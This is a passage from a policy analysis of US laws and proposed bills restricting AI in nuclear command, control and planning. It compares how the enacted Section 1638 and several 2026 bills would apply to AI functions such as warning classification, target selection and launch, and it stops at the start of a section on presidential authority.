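# Legal restrictions on AI in nuclear command and planning: whether they change secret military practice, and how compliance could be verified

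## How nuclear command and planning work, and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that warns a government of attack, informs its leader's decision about using nuclear weapons, and transmits the order to the forces. The American version comprises, by some estimates, about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Sustaining and modernising them is projected to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Many of the systems date from the Cold War and run on analog electronics. Their replacements are digital, so how much artificial intelligence to put in them is now a practical question.

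Legislatures, above all Congress, have begun to answer that question with laws. But the government keeps most details of these systems secret, so outsiders may never learn whether a law changed what any officer or engineer did.

Any such rule also has to fit a system with two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, treats this "always/never rule" as the foundation of the system. A restriction on AI is meant to strengthen the "never" side, and the military would naturally worry that it could weaken the "always" side.

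### From warning to launch

Public accounts of a nuclear decision usually start with an enemy missile launch. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and ground radars track the missile. Officers look for both kinds of evidence because they rely on different physics and tend to fail for different reasons. This is officially called dual phenomenology.

Invented numbers can show how much a second, independent sensor helps. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor that never misses a real missile raises a false alarm one day in ten thousand. About 99 of every 100 alarms will then be false. If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a hundred million days, and an alarm from both is about 99% likely to be real. Software that merges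 the two data streams before anyone looks at them could undo this gain, because a single flaw in its model might corrupt both readings, so their errors would no longer be independent.

Computers already do part of the work of detecting an attack. The SAGE air-defence network, begun in the 1950s, processed radar data by computer, and American satellites of the 1970s recognised missile plumes automatically. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking objects and human operators interpreting the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. According to news reports in September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to build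 technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts miss. Both are development projects, and neither shows that a machine-learning model is now part of the warning chain that reaches the president.

Two commands share that chain. US Space Command runs the sensors and the system that fuses their data. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which would also carry out a launch order, is responsible for the overall integrity of the warning system. This division appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written questions to STRATCOM's current commander before his confirmation. A restriction that named only STRATCOM would not cover Space Command's part of the chain.

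If checks support the warning, the military connects the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders in a series of scripted conferences. The participants first assess the warning, then confirm the attack and review responses, and finally oversee transmission of the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer on launch authority, a missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after subtracting the time for mechanical steps, the president has less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. The president alone makes the decision. Officers advise the president and transmit the order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it.

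The president picks from a book of prepared war plans, which reportedly travels in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps near the president. If there is time, the president can instead ask STRATCOM to draw up other options. STRATCOM has been most open about wanting AI for this task. Gen. Anthony Cotton, who led the command until late 2025, said in November 2024 that it would be much nicer to answer a president's request for a particular action with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects this and similar remarks. Cotton also said that STRATCOM has no machine like the one that runs the war in the film *WarGames*, and never will.

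After choosing an option, the president proves their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, then issues an emergency action message, a short encrypted order sent over several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together at each critical point, and most weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that open only with an authorised code.

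Officials have proposed one use for AI in this last stage, which is routing the message. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a 2025 symposium that signals will travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and that a human operator will not be able to work out the safest path. Hays adds that AI might also help with authentication and spotting anomalies, but cautions that the locks were designed to slow things down, which conflicts with using software built for speed. Officials rule out letting AI make the decision itself. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, said at the same event that a human will always decide and that the human will be the president.

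### The planning cycle

Most of the strike options a president could choose from are prepared long before a crisis. Nuclear planning means choosing targets, matching weapons to them and preparing those options, and it starts with the president's guidance on what the weapons are for. The under secretary of defense for policy leads the writing of more detailed employment guidance. STRATCOM turns that guidance into plans, which civilian officials in the Pentagon review.

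STRATCOM turns the guidance into a list of targets, and planners then assign weapons to each. The real criteria are secret, but the basic arithmetic is public. If one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a bunker, two that succeed or fail independently have a 91% chance and three have about 97%. The third warhead adds about six percentage points and can't then be used for anything else. Making that choice for every target on a long list, with limits on timing and on damage to nearby towns, is a large optimisation problem of a kind that suits computers very well. Planners group the assignments into options, from limited strikes to very large ones. For decades these options made up a single master plan. The Pentagon now keeps them within its ordinary system of operations plans and adds what it calls adaptive planning, which produces tailored options as a crisis unfolds.

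AI could help at every stage of this cycle, though officials have discussed only some of them. Cotton named processing intelligence imagery and tracking the status of American forces, and defended AI for "planning efforts, efficiencies" as distinct from decisions. In October 2024 he said that STRATCOM was developing decision support tools, meaning software that sorts information or drafts recommendations while a person formally decides. The command has not publicly said that a machine-learning model picks targets or assigns warheads. Someone has probably looked into it, but that is a guess. Analysts outside government have also called for using AI to rehearse how an enemy might react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how a conflict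 might escalate, but thinks that cutting human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

Prepared plans go through months of guidance and civilian review. If software can draft a new option in Cotton's couple of minutes, while the president waits, some of that work would move into the ten-minute decision window, when few people can review it. The official statements do not discuss this shift, and a law that covers only the final decision would not prevent it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes the decision-making process from the systems that support it, and predicts that AI will enter both over the next decade.

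### What STRATCOM has said, and what others infer

The fullest official statement is Cotton's testimony to the Senate in March 2025. He said that STRATCOM "will use" AI to enable and accelerate human decision-making, that AI will remain subordinate to human authority, and that the United States will keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop nuclear use. The human-in-the-loop pledge repeats one in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. Cotton also described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that the architecture contained little AI at the time.

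A human in the loop means that a person must take a positive action before a system's output takes effect. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the time, information and authority to reject the output. An officer who clicks "accept" on every recommendation is in the loop but may not have meaningful control. Read literally, the word "informing" in the pledge covers the filtering of sensor data as well as the launch order, and it is hard to see how a person could approve each discarded radar track.

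Adm. Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). He has revealed less in his public remarks. In August 2026 Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reported Correll's opening address to STRATCOM's annual symposium. Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems alongside modernising NC3 among the Pentagon's current tasks, which does not establish that AI is being integrated into NC3. Before the address, a Senate committee had sent him 120 written questions, none of them about AI in nuclear command. His answers mention AI twice, once about mapping the electromagnetic spectrum and once about the technical education of senior officers.

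Outside observers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command and planning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, although AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article in The New Republic, infers from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering indirectly, through "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's missile launch or to prevent it by sabotage, cyberattack or a strike on the launcher. *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 ChinaTalk interview with two former US arms control officials, also describes AI as starting to creep into command and early warning.

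These accounts are more compatible than they seem. An intelligence tool that the Pentagon bought for conventional war can shape what a president hears about an enemy's missiles, even if no one decided to put AI into NC3. Cotton made a similar connection in October 2024, when he promised that superior AI would help to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). The evidence that AI enters nuclear command through conventional tools is circumstantial, but a law about "nuclear" systems would miss this route most easily.

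### The military case and the worries

The main argument for AI is that it could give leaders more time. If better software determines two minutes sooner whether a warning is real, a leader with ten minutes to decide would have twelve, and more advisers could join the call. Software could also identify a failing sensor before it causes a false alarm, as technical faults have done several times. Networks under cyberattack or jamming may need repair faster than people can manage, especially as digital equipment replaces analog. Neuman also made a competitive argument, saying in remarks reported by TWZ that a military that gives AI no thought is going to lose. People who want fewer nuclear accidents have reason to take most of these arguments seriously, because a warning system that raises fewer false alarms is safer for everyone.

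But nothing obliges commanders to spend the saved minutes on thought. They can act sooner instead, and a rival who expects that may hurry as well. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that builders of military AI are deliberately shortening the time between detection and decision, and that their systems produce more confident outputs and are more opaque than the ones they replace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* expects AI to be used first in early-warning sensors and decision support. The hazards it lists are automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt), invented outputs, exploitable software flaws, and damage to each side's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike.

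The standard example of human judgement in this field dates from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American Minuteman missiles in flight. Procedure required the duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, to pass the report up the chain of command. He did not, reasoning that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and the alarm turned out to be false.

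The United States had a false alarm too, on 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising moon. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, describes both incidents.

Petrov had knowledge about how wars start that the sensors could not provide. Agahi notes more generally that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context. A modern language model can hold a great deal of such context, but testing it is a harder problem. Engineers have recordings of many missile tests but none of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so nobody can measure how well a model recognises one.

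Opaque recommendations are a less obvious risk. A president with eight minutes and three ranked options will probably not ask about a fourth, so the software's ranking will already have shaped much of the decision. Officials answer that a person will check. Neuman said that a human must be in the loop because an output is only as good as the data behind it, and corrupted data may go unnoticed. Yet Neuman also argued for automated message routing because people cannot keep up. Although the two remarks concerned different tasks, a human check is mostly a formality where people cannot keep up and corrupted data may go unnoticed.

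US forces used AI to speed up conventional targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, and a strike on 28 February hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about unverified intelligence. Accounts differ on how far software was to blame, so the case is weak evidence here.

### Why the systems are secret

An enemy who knew how warning software weighs its data could design decoys to fool it or corrupt its training data, and one who knew the message routes could jam them. Secrecy also serves deterrence. Washington does not say whether it would retaliate on warning of an attack, after the first explosions or only once the attack was over, and Hays describes that silence as deliberate. Nor does it promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Correll told the Senate that "calculated ambiguity" about first use is the most effective way to deter nuclear-armed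 rivals. These are good reasons for secrecy, which extends to technical standards. Hays notes that even the Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified, and that older editions of its public handbook on nuclear matters said more about launch messages than the current one does. Outsiders therefore cannot read the standard that the software has to meet, let alone check the software against it.

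### The forms a restriction can take

Five kinds of rule recur in this field. They differ in what they require and in what an overseer would have to find to show a breach.

| Form | What it does | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of policy | Declares an aim in statute, without forbidding an act or attaching a penalty | Very little, since it forbids nothing |
| Prohibition | Forbids a named act or use | Evidence of the act itself, probably inside a classified system |
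| Funding prohibition | Forbids spending public money on a named activity | A contract, a budget line or staff time |
| Reporting duty | Obliges an agency to tell Congress something, once or at intervals | A late, missing or evasive report |
| Internal directive | Sets rules that the Pentagon imposes on itself | Departure from orders, which the Pentagon itself investigates |

Congress has already used the mildest form, a statement of policy, to address AI and nuclear safeguards in the fiscal year 2025 version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress has also required many assessments and reports, including a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. The best-known internal rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. The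 2022 pledge to keep a human in the loop is weaker still, because it appears in a policy review that a later administration can replace.

A strongly worded rule may change practice less than a mild one. A ban on something no officer intends to do, such as letting a machine order a launch, may change nothing, while a routine reporting duty may force an office to list its AI tools for the first time. It therefore matters whether each rule changes what planners and engineers do or only states the country's principles. A change in practice would leave traces, most of them classified, such as a rewritten requirement, a new contract clause, or a tool that a programme office dropped or rebuilt.

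## What the enacted and proposed rules forbid

Since 2023, members of Congress have produced seven main texts to limit AI in nuclear weapons or in planning strikes, but only one is law. The texts differ enough in wording that one would ban software that another would not, though they look similar because each seems to say that people, not machines, should launch nuclear weapons.

### What is law in December 2026

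The enacted text is Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a public database of AI legislation, reproduces it. The first half of the section is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that mostly favors AI. Congress thought machine learning could make warning and communications networks more secure and planning more efficient, which might reduce collateral damage. It added that the tools must not make nuclear weapons easier to compromise.

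The second half of the section states the policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ...".

It is hard to see what would breach this section. It names no responsible official and uses "should" where a command would use "shall". It does not define AI or "nuclear safeguards", which usually means inspections of civilian nuclear material but evidently means something else here. It has no exceptions because it forbids nothing. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". That is a fair description of the aim, but nothing in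 the statute would secure it.

The legal research group LawAI highlights several AI provisions added by the next year's act, including a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of these is a nuclear restriction.

The FY2027 act could change this, but Congress has not finished it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate on 15 June as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July, but the Senate's stalled. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026),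 a commentary dated 17 November, called the act's future uncertain.

Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a common text at the end of November. Some of its contents remained open in December. In a memo of 3 December, the Pentagon planned further work with Congress that month on powers for a new autonomous warfare command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. As of early December 2026, neither chamber's AI language is binding. If the session ends in January without a final act, both bills die and the new Congress starts again.

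### Bans on a machine launch

In 2023 Sen. Ed Markey and Rep. Ted Lieu, with Reps. Don Beyer and Ken Buck, introduced the first serious attempt at a restriction, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal money for using an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch.

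The bill was narrower than its mention of targets suggests. The term "autonomous weapon system" usually means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A program that ranks targets on a planner's computer is not a weapon system. The prohibition also applied only where meaningful human control was missing, and people can disagree about how much control is meaningful.

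Lieu also proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* reports that the amendment had support from both parties and that senior military leaders said they were already following the principle. The funding prohibition did not become law.

Three years later Sen. Elissa Slotkin proposed a shorter rule. Her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 17 March, would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The clause refers to executing a launch, which is different from deciding on one, but her office's summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act*, justifies it by arguing that the decision to launch should belong to the commander in chief alone.

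Two invented cases show the gap between the clause and the summary:

- A model reads the warning data and recommends a strike. The president accepts the recommendation without asking a question, and crews launch the missiles by hand. The software has executed nothing, so the bill is not breached.
- A president deliberates for an hour with every adviser on the line and orders a strike. Software then sends the final command to the missiles. That is a breach, although a person made the decision with great care.

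The clause therefore does more to protect the two-person procedures at the end of the chain than the judgement at the start. That protection is still useful because those procedures guard against unauthorised launches. The nuclear clause has no exceptions. The bill lets the secretary of defense waive its rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but the waiver does not cover nuclear weapons.

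The American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. But a bill's language often reaches the defence act even when the bill itself does not pass. In June Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that the language would probably appear in the committee's base text, the draft its members start from, and that this would signal agreement between the parties. The committee did adopt a nuclear clause, but took most of the wording from a different bill.

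Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", under rigorous human oversight. But it would forbid the secretary of defense to use either "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon".

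The clause is slightly odd because, read literally, it stops the secretary from automating a decision that only the president can make. A sensible lawyer would read it as forbidding the Pentagon to run a system that decides in the president's place. But none of the 2026 bills binds the White House or the CIA, so they would not cover an adviser who asked a commercial chatbot about retaliation and then briefed the president.

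The word "for" is a bigger problem. Using AI for a decision could mean letting the software make the decision or letting it help. The second reading would outlaw almost any decision support that reaches the president in a crisis. That reading fits badly with a policy of maximising AI, so the first is more likely, but the bill does not define "decision" or settle which reading is correct.

The Coons-Reed bill is broader than Slotkin's in that it covers "autonomy" as well as AI, and it defines autonomy to include any capability that makes an action automatic. The ban would therefore cover a simple circuit that launched missiles when it lost contact with headquarters, even if the circuit used no machine learning. The bill is weaker in that its prohibitions apply "except as may be provided in another statute". Congress can always override an old law with a new one, so this exception matters mainly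 for statutes already in force, which the ban would leave intact. No public statute appears to authorise a machine to decide on a launch, so the exception may well have no effect.

The Senate committee included most of this in its NDAA. Section 1647 of Senate Bill 4784 has the same heading as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the language to that bill and another by Sen. Mark Kelly and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, and reports that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee's ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

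The added word "detonation" closes a small gap, because in ordinary speech an aircraft drops a gravity bomb rather than launching it. But every fuze sets off its warhead automatically, so a ban on automatic detonation would outlaw all fuzes. The word "decision" prevents this, since a person decides on the strike and the fuze only carries it out. Drafters who want to avoid Slotkin's problem with "execution" therefore have a reason to choose "decision", even though it leaves the last steps of a launch uncovered.

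Slotkin's clause and the Coons-Reed ban both restrict use and do not mention preparation. Under either, an office could develop and test a system that decides on a launch, as long as nobody connected it to the nuclear command system. Section 1511 of the same committee's bill, which deals with a different concern, does cover preparation. It forbids the Pentagon to reduce the alert level of intercontinental missiles "or prepare to reduce" it, and bars spending as well as any other action to that end.

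### Gillibrand's ban on choosing targets

Only one of the 2026 texts, S. 4656, would forbid AI in nuclear planning itself. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Section 6(a)(1) would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", or for executing a launch or detonation. The ban on executing a launch or detonation closely resembles Slotkin's clause, but the Senate committee's bill has no counterpart to the ban on target selection.

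The bill does not define "selection". Suppose analysts have 1,000 possible sites and STRATCOM has weapons for 200 of them. Software ranks the sites, and planners study only the top 250 before they choose. People have selected every target on the final list, but the software's ranking excluded 750 sites without planners looking at them. Whether the software was used for the selection of targets depends on whether "selection" includes excluding sites.

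The definition of AI widens the ban further. Gillibrand's bill, like the Slotkin and Coons-Reed bills, takes its definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The rest of the definition narrows this a little, but an optimisation program without machine learning could arguably still qualify. STRATCOM probably already uses such programs to build its target lists, though whether it does is not public. If so, the ban could cover tools that planners have relied on for years.

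The bill forbids the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapons, but for nuclear targeting it forbids only the "use" of AI. The Pentagon could therefore buy and test an AI targeting tool without breaching the clause, as long as it didn't use the results in a real plan.

Section 6(b) exempts AI for cybersecurity, for warnings of specific threats to military personnel and installations, and for uses to which "the person concerned" consents. The drafters evidently wrote these exceptions for the bill's limits on domestic surveillance, but they apply to everything in subsection (a), including the nuclear clause. A lawyer might argue that choosing a nuclear target to remove a threat to a base counts as force protection. The argument is weak, because the exception covers identifying, assessing and warning of threats and does not mention striking back.

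A more serious difficulty is that, on a quick reading, section 3 of the bill sets up an approval process for uses that section 6 bans. Section 3 creates a class of "high-consequence" applications, which the Pentagon can deploy only with written approval from a very senior official. The list of uses that the secretary must place in this class begins with AI for selecting nuclear targets or executing a nuclear launch, both of which section 6 forbids.

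Sections 3 and 6 do not strictly contradict each other. Section 3 bars an official from approving such an application unless it meets certain conditions, which limits a power to approve but does not create one. An official who always refused would comply with both sections, so the ban should prevail. The summary from Senator Gillibrand's office, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), supports this result. It describes section 6 as prohibiting AI for nuclear use and target selection, and it lists no exception for nuclear planning.

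On that reading, however, the nuclear entry in section 3 does almost nothing, and courts try not to read part of a law as pointless. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that section 6 bans only software that chooses targets by itself, and that section 3 lets officials approve software that helps people to choose. The lawyer could cite section 4, which makes it policy that AI may support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other decision-support functions, but may not replace human judgement.

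The bill's wording partly defeats this argument. The next entry on the section 3 list covers AI "in support of lethal targeting decisions", including target recommendation. The drafters did not use this language in the nuclear entry, so that entry probably means the same kind of selection as section 6. But this reading narrows the ban, because software that only recommends nuclear targets would then fall under the lethal targeting entry, where a senior official can approve it.

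Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance also appear in both sections, but those bans have exceptions, and section 3 governs the uses the exceptions allow. The nuclear ban has no comparable exceptions. The drafters may have copied the list of bans into the list of approvals without checking whether any nuclear use was left to approve. Congress could easily fix the overlap by deleting the nuclear entry from section 3 or changing it to AI "in support of" nuclear targeting. Either change would publicly settle a question that government lawyers would otherwise probably settle in a classified memo.

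### The House text

The House committee chose guidelines rather than a ban. Its text tells the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the provision, which would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. The text lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommendations to attack. The first three roughly describe the nuclear planning cycle.

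The quoted wording neither mentions nor excludes nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike is an employment of force. The secretary of defense would have to issue the guidelines, and officers would have to follow them. The text forbids nothing else, so the Pentagon could comply by issuing permissive guidelines.

"Materially influence" is the rule's loosest term. One possible test is whether the decision would have been different without the software, but this is very hard to apply because nobody runs the planning process a second time without it. In practice, "support" determines most of what the rule covers, because almost every planning tool supports a decision and the drafters joined the verbs with "or".

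### One strike plan, eight functions

The table compares the rules by applying them to one imaginary strike plan. In the first seven rows, software does the task and an officer approves the result. In the last row, the president has ordered a strike and software sends the launch command. A "yes" means a ban applies, except in the House column, where it means only that the Pentagon must have guidelines. "As policy" means Section 1638 addresses the subject without forbidding anything.

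| AI function | Section 1638 (law) | Markey-Lieu | Slotkin | Gillibrand, section 6 | Coons-Reed and Senate committee | House text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a warning | No | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Finding candidate targets | No | No | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Ranking targets | No | No | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Assigning weapons | No | No | No | Only if it drops targets | No | Yes |
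| Planning routes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drafting strike options | No | No | No | Arguable | No, unless "for" includes advice | Yes |
| Authenticating the order | As policy | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | Doubtful |
| Launching on the president's order | As policy | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful |

Most entries in the table are "no". No ban covers the classification of a warning, although a false alarm at that stage could mislead everyone who acts later. Gillibrand's bill comes closest. Its definition of high-consequence applications mentions uses relating to nuclear command, control and communications, so the secretary could place warning software in that class and require approval, but is not obliged to.

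It is less clear whether software that assigns weapons also selects targets. Software that only matches warheads to targets people have fixed does not select any. But weapons are limited, so a program that maximises expected damage may leave a few approved targets without a weapon, which in effect removes them from the target list without any instruction to do so.

Drafting options raises the same question more sharply. For example, the president might ask for a limited option, and software might pick 12 sites from an approved list of 200 that people chose. Under Gillibrand's bill, the software's choice looks a lot like selecting targets, but it is probably lawful under the Senate committee's text because the president still decides whether to launch.

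Section 1638, the weakest text, best addresses the last two rows. It is the only one of the seven to mention the validation of command messages, and it refers to human action in the "execution" of presidential decisions. The Senate committee's ban is much more firmly worded but does not clearly cover either step. If the software in the last row had also taken the decision, all of the proposed bans would apply.

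### Launch alone, or targeting too?

A narrow ban may be worth more than an ambitious one because it is more likely to pass. Republicans and Democrats on the Senate committee agreed on a rule about launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association points out that their bill left out Gillibrand's targeting ban.

The narrow ban changes nothing for today's planners, which may be why agreement came easily. Military leaders were already describing the rule as their practice in 2023, and no general has asked for permission to let a machine start a nuclear war. But the ban might matter a great deal in the unlikely case that a later secretary wanted automatic retaliation, perhaps because an enemy's missiles had become too fast for the president to respond in time. A statute survives a change of administration, while a pledge in a policy review may not, so that secretary would have to ask Congress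 to change the law.

Supporters of a narrow rule can also argue that it is clearer. One person makes a launch decision, at a particular moment. Target selection takes months and involves analysts, planners, lawyers and civilian reviewers, and many of the steps use software of different ages. An officer who can't tell whether a useful tool is legal may abandon it, or more likely will ask for a legal opinion that allows it.

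This is a good objection to Gillibrand's wording but a weaker one to her aim, because Congress could define selection more exactly. For instance, it could forbid adding a site to the nuclear target list, or removing one, unless a named person had reviewed the evidence about that site. In the example with 1,000 sites, planners could still use the ranking to decide where to begin, but someone would have to review the other 750 before the list was final. That would be slow and expensive, and would remove much of the advantage of using AI. Whether the reviews are worth it depends on how often the ranking is wrong, which nobody outside STRATCOM can estimate.

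The main argument for a broad ban is that the important choices come before the decision to launch. A president with only a few minutes to decide chooses from options already prepared. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, speaking about conventional strikes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ordinary planning brings together many people with different expertise, whose differences act as checks and balances. An AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. If AI replaces ordinary planning, a rule that covers only the launch decision does not restore those checks.

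Groups of human planners are an imperfect standard, though. Cold War plans notoriously assigned several weapons to single targets, even though many experts worked on them. If software could meet the president's guidance with fewer warheads, or with fewer deaths in a nearby town, a broad ban would delay or prevent that improvement. Section 1638 mentions this kind of benefit when it refers to planning and collateral damage. Opponents of AI in targeting should acknowledge that people could die because planners did not use it.

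Few people can review an option that software drafts while the president waits, yet none of the seven texts distinguishes such crisis work from peacetime planning. A ban on new AI-selected targets during a crisis would preserve most of the benefits of using AI in peacetime planning while covering the riskiest use. STRATCOM would surely object, since its former commander hoped AI would give the president faster answers. That disagreement would have more substance than the dispute over whether a machine may decide to launch.

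Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, is between the camps. He told the magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but that controls should not constrain it needlessly and the difficulty will be loosening them in time as the tools improve. That worry is reasonable because, although Congress revisits defence policy every year, the fate of the FY2027 bill suggests that nobody should count on quick corrections.

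The autonomous weapons section of Slotkin's bill contains one possible remedy. The secretary may waive that section's ban if a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people doing the same job in the same conditions, so the restriction loosens as the technology improves. Such a rule would be hard to apply to nuclear targeting, because nobody has a record of nuclear strikes from which to calculate the human error rate. Planners could compare software with experts on narrower tasks, such as identifying a buried command post in an image, but this would be only a partial test.

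A firm ban on machine launch decisions, together with conditions on planning tools, seems better on balance than a ban on "selection" as Gillibrand's bill now words it. Section 3 of that bill already has most of the conditions, including testing, legal review, records and a named approving official. A small change of wording would make it clearly cover software that recommends nuclear targets. The negotiators in Congress are working from other texts, the Senate committee's ban and the House committee's guidelines. If they simply combined the two, the law would forbid a machine to decide on a launch but leave the Pentagon to write its own rules for nearly everything in the table.

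## Turning a law into classified orders and contracts

Planners at STRATCOM work from orders, checklists and software, and most will probably never read the defence act. A rule from Congress reaches them only after several offices have interpreted it and rewritten it for their own purposes. Any of these offices can weaken the rule, usually without breaking the law.

Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for "the selection of targets" is a useful test because it would restrict work that planners may already do with software. Suppose Congress enacted this exact wording and STRATCOM had a tool that ranked 1,000 possible sites, of which planners studied only the top 250. Someone would have to decide whether the tool was still legal.

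### What "selection" means to a government lawyer

Executive branch lawyers would be the first to decide what the law requires. STRATCOM has its own legal staff, and the Pentagon's general counsel can overrule them. The hardest questions go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. That office chooses which opinions to publish, and it would be very unlikely to publish one about nuclear targeting software.

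A prohibition has force at this stage because officials dislike signing anything that an investigator could later call approval of an illegal act. A favourable legal opinion removes that worry, and the Pentagon's existing terminology would make one easy to write. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lets a semi-autonomous weapon cue potential targets to an operator, as long as the operator controls the decision to select them. A lawyer could argue by analogy that the officer who approves the final target list selects the targets, while the ranking tool only cues them. The ban would then cover only software that writes the list by itself, which STRATCOM presumably doesn't have.

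An opposing lawyer could quote the same directive. It defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which fairly describes forwarding 250 sites and dropping 750. It also specifies that a general class of targets is not a specific group. So if an officer approved "mobile launchers in this region" and software found the individual launchers, the software, not the officer, would have selected the targets. This matters most for options that software drafts in a crisis, when officers have time to approve little more than a category.

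Both readings are defensible. Without a definition in the statute, lawyers whose clients want to keep the tool will choose between them. Courts would be unlikely to correct that choice, because a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, which is hard to do when the planning program is secret.

### How far Congress may direct the commander in chief

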